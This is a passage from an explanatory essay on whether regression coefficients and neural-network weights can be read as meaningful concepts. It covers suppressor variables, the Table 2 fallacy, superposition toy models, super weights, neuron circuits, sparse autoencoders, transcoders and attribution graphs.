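The result is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only channel 1 differs between the classes. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the corrected numbers a pattern. Their general formula uses the covariance of the data from both classes together, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1 and gives (2.67, 0), also proportional to (1, 0). For a model with a single output, each number in the pattern is proportional to the covariance between one input and that output.

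Filters and patterns can also differ greatly with more channels. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid, where a distractor overlapped with part of the signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to 0.76, and a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero gave 0.65. After the correction, all the versions reached between 0.96 and 0.99. Setting more weights to zero didn't solve the problem, because a classifier may need the weights on irrelevant channels to cancel noise.

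Statisticians call an input like channel 2 a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes how one could mislead a doctor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease raises a blood marker by 5 units, and that the normal level is 50 in men and 40 in women. A good model subtracts 10 from the marker if the patient is a man, so sex has a large coefficient even if men and women get the disease equally often. A doctor who sees that coefficient may conclude that sex affects the risk.

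### The Table 2 fallacy

Even when every input is related to the outcome, the coefficients in one regression may measure different kinds of effects. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this problem after the layout of epidemiology papers, which usually describe the participants in Table 1 and list all the coefficients of a regression in Table 2. Listing them together suggests that readers can interpret them all in the same way.

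Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. Smoking and age may affect both HIV infection and stroke, so the researchers include them to avoid attributing their effects to HIV:

log odds of stroke = b0 + b1 × HIV + b2 × smoking + b3 × age

If the model is correct and leaves out nothing important, b1 is the total effect of HIV. But b2 covers only part of the effect of smoking. The regression holds HIV fixed, so b2 leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. The coefficient of age leaves out even more, because age may affect both smoking and HIV.

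Suppose smoking directly causes 4 extra strokes per 1,000 smokers and raises their rate of HIV by 10 percentage points, and HIV causes 20 extra strokes per 1,000 infected people. These numbers are invented and use plain risks instead of log odds. The total effect of smoking is 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6 extra strokes per 1,000 smokers, but in a regression that includes HIV, the coefficient on smoking is only the direct effect, 4. Someone deciding whether to fund a stop-smoking programme needs the total effect.

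The coefficients of smoking and age can also be wrong when the coefficient of HIV is right. Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured factor that affects smoking and stroke but has no direct effect on HIV. Holding smoking fixed blocks the path from this factor to HIV, so the coefficient of HIV, b1, is still correct. But the coefficient of smoking, b2, now mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of the factor. The coefficient of age is also biased. If age and the factor both lead people to smoke, then among people who smoke equally, those whose age does not account for their smoking are more likely to have the factor. The coefficient of age therefore includes some of the factor's effect on stroke.

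The usual advice, given in *Reflection on modern methods*, is to fit a separate model for each effect of interest. To estimate the total effect of smoking, for example, a researcher would leave HIV out of the model. A primer for stroke researchers, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, goes further and says the coefficients of the adjustment variables are not worth reporting. *Table 2 Fallacy* (Tennant, 2020), subtitled "why interpretation needs more than transparency", discusses the problem in algorithms that approve loans and diagnose diseases.

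### Whether visible coefficients help people

An expert might avoid all the problems described so far. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether ordinary people benefit from seeing coefficients. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. Some saw a model with two inputs (bathrooms and square footage), and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the coefficients, and the other half saw a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

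In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw each prediction. People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) guessed significantly better than the other groups. In a pilot for a later experiment, people with this version also made price estimates closer to the model's before seeing its prediction, probably because they had learned the two coefficients. But people who saw all eight coefficients guessed worse than every other group, including those who saw none. This comparison was not planned in advance, though the second experiment gave the same result. The eight-input model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, because rooms correlate with bedrooms and bathrooms, as in the four flats above. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this may have confused people.

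Understanding the two-input model did not help people use it better. On typical apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, although participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's prediction was far too high. The bathrooms alone added 3 × $350,000 = $1,050,000. In the first experiment, people who could see the coefficient corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box, even though the coefficient could have helped them notice the problem.

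| Experiment | Participants | Setting | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing a model | No significant difference |
| 4, without warning | 397 | Two inputs only | Worse |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

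The researchers think the harm arose because the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, since a simple warning removed most of the difference. People in the first two experiments may also have stayed close to their own guess of the model's prediction, which was still on the screen. This can't be the whole explanation, because the harm also appeared in the fourth experiment, which had no such guess.

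These results come from one model and from people recruited online, and data scientists might do better. The researchers themselves did better, using the large coefficient on bathrooms to design apartments on which the model would fail. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black-box model.

### Reading the model and reading the world

A defender of coefficients can accept all of these examples, because each coefficient describes exactly what its model does. The regression on area and rooms subtracts 25,000 euros for each room, whatever buyers think of small rooms. The brain classifier adds twice the reading of channel 2. People make mistakes when they treat a fact about the model as a fact about flats, brains or patients.

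For many purposes, the fact about the model matters most. Lipton says that the credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression partly because it is interpretable. Customers can improve one of the inputs, their debt ratio, by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same as before. The coefficient correctly shows that their score will rise, but they are no more able to repay a loan. Lipton also discusses a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor should not conclude that asthma protects people, but a hospital should know that the model would give asthma patients a lower priority.

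Linear models also have an exact formula for converting one reading to the other, which is to multiply by the covariance matrix. Haufe and colleagues expect nonlinear models to have such a formula only in very special cases, and suggest estimating the pattern from data instead.

Even in the linear case, the pattern does not always describe the world correctly. For least squares with one outcome, Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with the outcome, which can be calculated one input at a time without fitting a regression. The correction removes the adjustment for other inputs, and sometimes that adjustment is necessary. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* discusses an example in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients die. The treatment has no correlation with death, so its pattern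 is zero. But sex affects both who gets the treatment and who dies, and once sex is in the regression, the treatment has a non-zero coefficient. If sex is the only common cause, the coefficient describes the treatment's effect better than the pattern does. Choosing between the coefficient and the pattern requires knowing what causes what, as the Table 2 fallacy also shows.

Wilming and colleagues propose that an explanation method should rate an input as important only if that input is statistically related to the outcome. They tested common methods on simulated images in which some pixels were statistically unrelated to the outcome but helped a linear classifier cancel noise. LIME, a popular method that fits a small linear model around a single prediction, scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on patterns scored close to 1. The test is good for a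 doctor who wants to learn about a disease, but it penalises a method for correctly reporting that the classifier uses those pixels.

A person studying a network usually wants to know what the network does, and so needs the reading that this test penalises. The XOR network shows why. Its last step is output = h2 − 2·h1, and across the four possible inputs the covariance of the output with h1 is −0.125, while its covariance with h2 is exactly 0. The pattern is therefore proportional to (−1, 0), as if h2 were irrelevant. Yet removing h2 makes the output wrong for three of the four inputs. The weights −2 and 1 describe the mechanism correctly, and the pattern leaves out half of it. (A test for any statistical relationship would detect h2, because the output is 1 exactly when h2 is 1, but it would not reveal how the network uses h2.)

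Patterns are useful for naming neurons. If a neuron received the two brain channels with weights of 1 and 2, someone who named it after its largest weight would choose channel 2, although the neuron detects the difference that appears only in channel 1. The pattern (1, 0) is a better guide to its name, though the weights better explain how it works. The covariance formula applies exactly to the weighted sum inside a neuron because that sum is linear. But the formula also requires the neuron's inputs on a sample of data, so the weights alone are not enough to calculate the pattern.

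## The case that concepts are spread over many weights

Each regression coefficient belongs to one named input, even though it can mislead people. Many researchers doubt that a weight in a trained network belongs to any one thing. They think a network stores each concept across many weights and uses each weight for many concepts. Some conclude that nobody will be able to read a large network's weights as human concepts, either individually or in groups.

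### Distributed representations

Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described this kind of storage in a 1986 book chapter, *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. A local representation instead gives each concept its own unit, such as one for dogs and another for cats. Four units that can be on or off have room for four concepts in the local scheme, but they can form 16 patterns. Similar concepts can also have similar patterns, so what a network learns about dogs partly carries over to cats.

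Sharing units between concepts makes a network harder to read. If the concepts of dog and cat share units, they also share the weights leading out of those units, so changing one of these weights can affect the network's answers about both animals.

### A network that stores sixteen statements

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that in some networks no separable part represents any one belief. They trained a small network to judge 16 statements about animals, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, with 73 parameters including biases. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither statement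 was in its training data.

The researchers wrote each statement as a code of 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property. From their list of codes, one can count how many statements switch on each input:

| Inputs | On for | Statements out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | dogs, cats, fish | 16 |
| 3 and 4 | fish | 5 |
| 5 and 6 | cats | 5 |
| 7 and 8 | dogs | 6 |
| 9 and 10 | nothing | 0 |
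| 11 and 12 | paws, fleas, legs, scales | 9 |
| 13 and 14 | fur, fleas, legs, fins | 10 |
| 15 and 16 | fur, paws, fleas, gills | 9 |

No weight in the network is used only for "Dogs have fur." Each input has a weight to each of the four hidden units. The weights from input 1 carry a signal for all 16 statements, and even those from input 5 carry one for five statements. The network uses the output weights and the biases in every answer.

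Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with how people ordinarily think of beliefs. Henry can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. Inspector Clouseau might infer that the butler is lying from his belief that the village hotel is closed or from his belief that the morning train is out of service, and it makes sense to ask which belief he used. Each belief is a separate state that can affect one inference without affecting another. The network uses the same weights for every answer, so Ramsey and colleagues hold that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur contributed to a particular answer.

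They also trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and the differences did not correspond to the added fact in any systematic way.

They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs as people ordinarily think of them do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, does not exist. Philosophers call this view eliminativism about beliefs.

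### Replies to Ramsey, Stich and Garon

Some philosophers reply by defending the ordinary idea of belief. Bogdan (2015) argues that everyday talk about beliefs is a practice of sharing information about other people, which does not commit anyone to a particular design of the mind. Frances Egan points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that quantum physics does not vindicate the everyday idea of solid objects either, but this does not mean there are no tables. Both could be right even if the weights are unreadable, because their replies are about what beliefs are.

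Other critics suggested that a belief could be a pattern of activity inside the network, such as the one "Dogs have fur" produces on the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last. Someone may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas the pattern exists only while the network processes the statement. The critics then suggested that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But this disposition depends on the same weights as the dispositions for all the other statements, so one cannot isolate it as the cause of an answer.

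The most relevant objection for reading weights is that the network might store facts separately in a way that is hard to notice. A computer can scatter one sentence of a document across many memory addresses. Nobody could find the sentence by glancing at the memory, but someone who understood the system could delete it without changing the rest of the document. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out something similar in their networks, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. They think critics must show that it is likely.

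Their second network does have a few weights that matter for only one fact, although most of its weights are shared. "Fish have eggs" is the only statement whose code switches on inputs 9 and 10, so deleting the eight weights from those inputs would leave the answers to the other 16 statements unchanged. The network might still accept "Fish have eggs", because the rest of the code goes through shared weights. This partial separation also results from the choice of codes, so it is not evidence that training separates facts.

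### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network can share weights among concepts in an orderly way. Their model squeezes a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to recover the features:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the shorter list, and x′ is the model's reconstruction of x. W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

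Elhage and colleagues trained this model with five features and two dimensions. When the features were almost always on, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was off 80 per cent of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

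Suppose the five features are that a text is in French, or mentions dogs, football, cooking or law. If each direction has length 1 and the pentagon starts at an arbitrary angle of 30 degrees, the weights for each feature are the cosine and sine of its angle. Calling the two numbers in h "p" and "q" gives

p = 0.866 × French − 0.208 × dogs − 0.995 × football − 0.407 × cooking + 0.743 × law

q = 0.500 × French + 0.978 × dogs + 0.105 × football − 0.914 × cooking − 0.669 × law

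Each line is one row of W and contains a weight for each of the five features, so neither p nor q stands for a single feature.

For a French text with none of the other features, p is 0.866 and q is 0.500. To recover the features, the model multiplies p and q by each feature's two weights and adds the products. For dogs, this gives 0.866 × (−0.208) + 0.500 × 0.978 = 0.309. These are all five results before the bias and the ReLU:

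| Feature | Angle from French | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0° | 1 |
| Dogs | 72° | 0.309 |
| Football | 144° | −0.809 |
| Cooking | 216° | −0.809 |
| Law | 288° | 0.309 |

The text has nothing to do with dogs or law, but both get a positive value because their directions are close to the French direction. The four values other than the 1 are interference.

The ReLU removes much of it by turning the two values of −0.809 into zero. A bias of −0.309 removes the rest, although it also lowers the value for French from 1 to 0.691. One can compare the options by switching on each feature alone and adding up the squared errors over the five cases, counting all the features as equally important:

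| Arrangement | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three ignored | 3 |
| Pentagon without ReLU | 7.5 |
| Pentagon with ReLU | 0.95 |
| Pentagon with ReLU and bias of −0.309 | 0.48 |

Without the ReLU, the pentagon has a larger error than ignoring three features. Shrinking all its weights reduces the error to 3 at best, which is the same as the error from ignoring three features. This agrees with the finding of Elhage and colleagues that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

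The calculation assumes that only one feature is on at a time. For a French text about football, the values for French and football are only 1 − 0.809 = 0.191 each, while the value for dogs is 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618. After the bias and the ReLU, French and football are both zero and dogs is 0.309, so the output wrongly indicates a text about dogs.

How much such mistakes matter depends on how often features occur together. If the features are independent, the probabilities are as follows:

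| Each feature is on in | Exactly one feature on | Two or more on | Share of texts with any feature that have two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of texts | 15.6% | 81.3% | 84% |
| 10% of texts | 32.8% | 8.1% | 20% |
| 1% of texts | 4.8% | 0.1% | 2% |

When features are rare, the model makes few mistakes of this kind and gains three extra features, so superposition is worthwhile. Superposition becomes more powerful in larger layers, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks.

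### What one of the ten weights means

In the pentagon, the weight from dogs to p is −0.208, so it lowers p by that amount when dogs is on. This changes all five recovered values, lowering French by 0.180 and law by 0.155, and raising football by 0.207, cooking by 0.085 and dogs by 0.043. Each change affects the output only if the recovered value is high enough to pass the bias and the ReLU, and that depends on the other features in the text.

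Removing the weight from the first step, while keeping it in the recovery step, changes the outputs for a text that mentions only dogs. The output for dogs falls slightly, from 0.691 to 0.648, and the output for French rises from 0 to 0.180. So although the weight leads out of dogs, it matters mostly because it keeps the output for French down when a text is about dogs. It does this by offsetting another weight, the 0.978 from dogs to q, and its effect would therefore change if that weight changed.

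An accurate description of this one weight is therefore long, conditional and dependent on other weights. The coefficient of area in the price formula has none of these problems. With 5,000 features instead of five, a weight could have up to 5,000 effects, most of them tiny.

The two weights from dogs are much easier to describe together, because the pair (−0.208, 0.978) is the direction that represents dogs. Superposition therefore makes single weights hard to read, but groups of weights may still be readable. A reader of the toy model can find these groups because the researchers chose the features. In a trained language model, nobody knows in advance what the features are, how many there are, or which directions represent them.

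### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers have found many polysemantic neurons in trained networks. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reproduces a well-known example from an image classifier, a unit whose most activating images resemble cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Elhage and colleagues report that some neurons in the models they studied match one clear feature, but that this seems rare in large language models.

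A polysemantic neuron makes every weight connected to it harder to read. If two neurons each respond to three unrelated things, the weight between them could matter for any of nine combinations. Some of these may be useful to the network, and others may be side effects.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that such neurons can also appear when features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. For example, two perpendicular features, each at 45 degrees to two neurons, would each activate both neurons, yet could be recovered without interference. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap and whether the features can still be recovered, regardless of what single neurons respond to.

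### Rounding weights and removing a super weight

If concepts depend on the combined effect of many weights, the exact value of each weight should matter little. Engineers rely on something like this when they compress language models, commonly by rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits. This leaves only 16 possible values within each group of weights, but with careful rounding the models usually lose little accuracy.

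For example, rounding the pentagon's ten weights to the nearest quarter turns 0.866 into 0.75, −0.208 into −0.25 and 0.105 into 0. When only one feature is on, it still has the highest recovered value in all five cases. That value is between 0.81 and 1.25, and no other feature's value exceeds 0.5.

Rounding is only weak evidence that weights are unreadable, though. It shows that a reader doesn't need to explain the difference between 0.866 and 0.75, which makes the task slightly easier. A regression can also still work after rounding, as the price formula would if 3,000 became 2,950.

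In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that certain language models contain a "super weight", a single parameter whose removal ruins the model. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that removing a single number can raise a model's perplexity by several orders of magnitude. Perplexity is another way to express cross-entropy, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It is about 15 for the model of Bushnaq and colleagues. A thousandfold increase would mean the model had lost nearly all its ability to predict text.

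In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the super weight is in the matrix that leads out of the neurons in an early MLP. It connects neuron 7,890 to number 2,533 in the token's list and causes a very large activation that persists through the later layers. Yu and colleagues found this activation in the same place whatever the prompt, so the activation does not seem to represent anything a text is about. People can say what the super weight connects and what happens if they remove it, but they cannot name a concept it stands for.

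Size alone does not make a weight a super weight. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) found that removing the largest weights did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. The largest weights in the Qwen model are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, which does depend on its super weights.

Super weights count against a simple version of the distributed view, because they show that a network can concentrate a vital function in one parameter. But they don't support reading weights as concepts, since even the most important weight in a model may not correspond to a human concept.

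### Small circuits of neurons

Recent work suggests that particular behaviours depend on fewer neurons than researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, set all but the top contributors to their average activations, and measured how much of the preference remained.

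About 200 of the almost 460,000 neurons in the model's MLPs were enough to preserve nearly all of it. That is about as few as researchers need with sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to pick out features from activations. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the outputs of each MLP, where a weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times as large when they used those outputs.

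They also studied how a conversational version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, their method selected 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led the model to name the capital of another state.

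One neuron in the group for saying a capital had the automatically generated description *the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals*. Changing that neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of this type. A concept may therefore involve many neurons while a few of them have most of the effect on a particular task.

These results are less encouraging for reading weights than for reading neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to preserve more than 80 per cent of the preference for the correct verb. Each connection also combines many weights, because a neuron affects later layers by adding to thousands of numbers in a token's list. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons and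 improving the automatic descriptions.

### Freiesleben's two tests for a concept

A unit can respond to a concept without representing it. Freiesleben proposes two tests for whether part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. Shi and colleagues similarly note that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

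Freiesleben finds little evidence that single units pass both tests. He discusses a study of image classifiers by Bau and colleagues (2017), which compared the regions of an image where a unit was active with the regions people had labelled as a concept, such as an airplane. The score was the area where the two regions overlapped divided by the total area they covered. A unit counted as matching a concept if it scored above 4 per cent, and even the best examples shown scored only about 30 per cent. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected category by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

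These numbers fit the idea that image classifiers distribute their concepts, as do experiments by Leavitt and Morcos. They added a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalized units for responding to only one category. Penalizing this could improve accuracy, while rewarding it reduced accuracy. There is therefore no general reason to expect ordinary training to produce units that people can name.

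Freiesleben says he would change his mind if shown a network in which single units respond to human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role. The capital neuron of Arora and colleagues comes close, since its description is fairly specific and changing the neuron alters the answer in a way that fits the description. But the test used only one type of question, and the neuron is one of several in its group. Freiesleben's evidence comes mostly from older image classifiers, so it is a poor guide to how common such neurons are in language models.

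### Concepts that people lack

Even if researchers could isolate every concept in a network, they might not recognise some of them. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. One reason is that noise too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that such noise can exploit real patterns that also help the classifier with new images. For example, a classifier might identify sweaters partly by a fine texture common in sweaters, while people look at the shape. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts of this kind than concepts that people use.

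Scientific models may provide other examples. Elhage and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands at first. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in an April 2025 essay that the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein data are often hard for people to understand, but that recent work shows interpretability research can help.

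Some networks have also arrived at human concepts independently. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, yet McGrath and colleagues (2021) found that it came to represent many concepts that human players use. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* cites this study and treats the general question as open.

A non-human concept may become human, because people learn new concepts. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. By that standard, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago, and the texture of sweaters would become one if researchers described it well enough for others to recognise it. Patterns that nobody could learn to recognise, even after long study, would be the most serious difficulty. Nobody knows how many of a network's concepts are like this.

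### Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should expect attempts to reverse engineer large networks to fail. They compare these networks to the weather and the brain, which also have huge numbers of parts joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and psychologists rarely explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of single neurons.

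Their main argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

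This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against reading the model piece by piece. People can read the entries in an encyclopedia even though nobody could compress the whole work into a paragraph. Similarly, a network that stores millions of facts could be impossible to summarise even if each fact were easy to find and understand. Elhage and colleagues want to decompose networks so that people can reason about a model without keeping all of it in mind. The encyclopedia analogy fails to the extent that the pieces interact, as they do in the pentagon, because the meaning of one piece then depends on many others.

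The problem of exceptions is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott think much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A simplified explanation leaves these cases out, and they are often the ones that matter most for safety. A circuit that preserves 80 or even 99 per cent of a behaviour on ordinary sentences could still miss them.

They also cite disappointing results. In 2021, researchers found that one neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most to other types. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task, and those parts explained the model's behaviour less well when the task's format changed slightly. The automated methods of Arora and colleagues can select the neurons for a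 question without months of work, which weakens the complaint about effort. However, their 50 questions about capitals all have the same form, so they do not test whether the explanation holds when the format changes.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, and infer that single components reveal little. This robustness has limits, since some models fail when a single weight, called a super weight, is removed.

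Hendrycks and Hiscott propose instead to study patterns of activity across many neurons and adjust those patterns directly, for example to make a model more honest. This approach also describes networks in human concepts, so they do not deny that such concepts exist in activations, but they doubt that researchers can explain, in terms a person could follow, how the weights produce them.

Researchers who reverse engineer networks reply that they have already found understandable mechanisms. In work that AI Impacts quotes, Olah and colleagues (2020) described an image classifier that detects cars by combining detectors for wheels and windows. They also described circuits that compute AND, OR or XOR from recognisable visual features. Elhage and colleagues propose that a network in superposition may be a noisy version of a much larger network in which each neuron represents one feature and most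 neurons are off at once. If they are right, weights that look meaningless in the original network could become readable once researchers find the larger network's features. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it only an assumption that AI systems reason in steps people can grasp. The toy models cannot settle this disagreement, because their creators chose the features.

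## The case for naming activations first and reading weights as links between them

Many interpretability researchers, including a large group at Anthropic, look for concepts in a model's activations before they try to read its weights. They treat a weight as a link that gets a meaning once both ends have names. On this view, the weight from x1 to h1 becomes readable when someone works out that h1 means "both inputs are on".

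### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give its equations, which in simplified notation are

a = ReLU(E·x + b)

x′ = D·a + c

Here x is the list of numbers that the language model computed for a token, and a is a much longer list with one number per feature. Each row of E is the direction that a feature reads, and each column of D is the direction that it writes. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

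loss = |x − x′|² + λ × (a1 + a2 + a3 + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the pentagon of French, dogs, football, cooking and law, a French text produced the activation (0.866, 0.500). A dictionary containing all five directions can reproduce this activation exactly with French at 1, which gives a penalty of 1 × λ. Dogs and law at 1.618 each also reproduce it exactly, because their directions lie on either side of French, but the penalty is then 3.236 × λ. The penalty therefore makes training favour the explanation with one feature. Training also has to find the directions themselves, by searching for a dictionary in which typical activations need only a few entries.

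*Towards Monosemanticity*, which appeared in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2023, used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The features come without names, so people name each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely.

Features are easy to mislabel. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a feature that responds when a model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. From sample texts, they first thought it meant "the sum ends in 5", which would also cover 7 + 8. They noticed the error only because they could check the feature on every two-digit addition, and a feature about refusing requests can't be checked so completely.

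### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder splits the activations at one point in the model into features that people can try to name. If feature A lies before an MLP and feature B after it, no fixed weight links them, because A's effect on B depends on which of the MLP's neurons are active.

A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using the same equations as a sparse autoencoder. The nonlinear step then happens inside each feature, as it does inside a neuron, and the path from one transcoder feature to the next contains only multiplication and addition. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

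Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

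### The weight between two features

When feature A has activation a, it adds a times its output direction to the token's list of numbers. A later feature B multiplies that list by its own input direction, number by number, and adds up the products. A's contribution to B's input is therefore

a × (output direction of A · input direction of B)

The part in brackets is the weight from A to B. Researchers call it a virtual weight because it isn't stored anywhere in the model.

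In an example with invented features and lists of only three numbers, "Paris" writes (2, 1, 0), "Texas" writes (0, 1, 2.5), and "France" reads (1, 0.5, −1).

Paris → France: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) = 2.5

Texas → France: 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 2.5 × (−1) = −2

With a bias of −0.5, the France feature computes

France = ReLU(2.5 × Paris − 2 × Texas − 0.5)

A text that mentions only Paris activates France at 2, and a text about Paris, Texas leaves it at 0. The 2.5 can be read almost like the 3,000 in the price formula, because raising Paris by one unit while Texas stays the same adds 2.5 to the input of France. A weight like this is the closest counterpart of a regression coefficient inside a network.

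It is imperfect because the 2.5 describes France's input, and below the threshold a change in that input has no effect. The number also depends on a choice of scale, as a neuron's weights do. In most transformers, a normalisation step divides the list by a number that varies from text to text.

Attention adds a second kind of link. An attention head that moves information from an earlier token first multiplies it by a matrix M, so the weight becomes

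(M × output direction of A) · input direction of B

If M swaps the first and third numbers, Paris reaches the later token as (0, 1, 2), and its weight to France there is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. A head that gives the earlier token 40 per cent of its attention scales this weight to −0.6. So Paris can promote France on its own token and suppress it on a later one, and the amount of suppression depends on the text.

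### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues avoid these complications by studying one prompt at a time. Like Golden, they freeze the attention pattern and the normalisation, so every feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features. They draw an attribution graph, with active features as nodes and contributions (activation times weight) as edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

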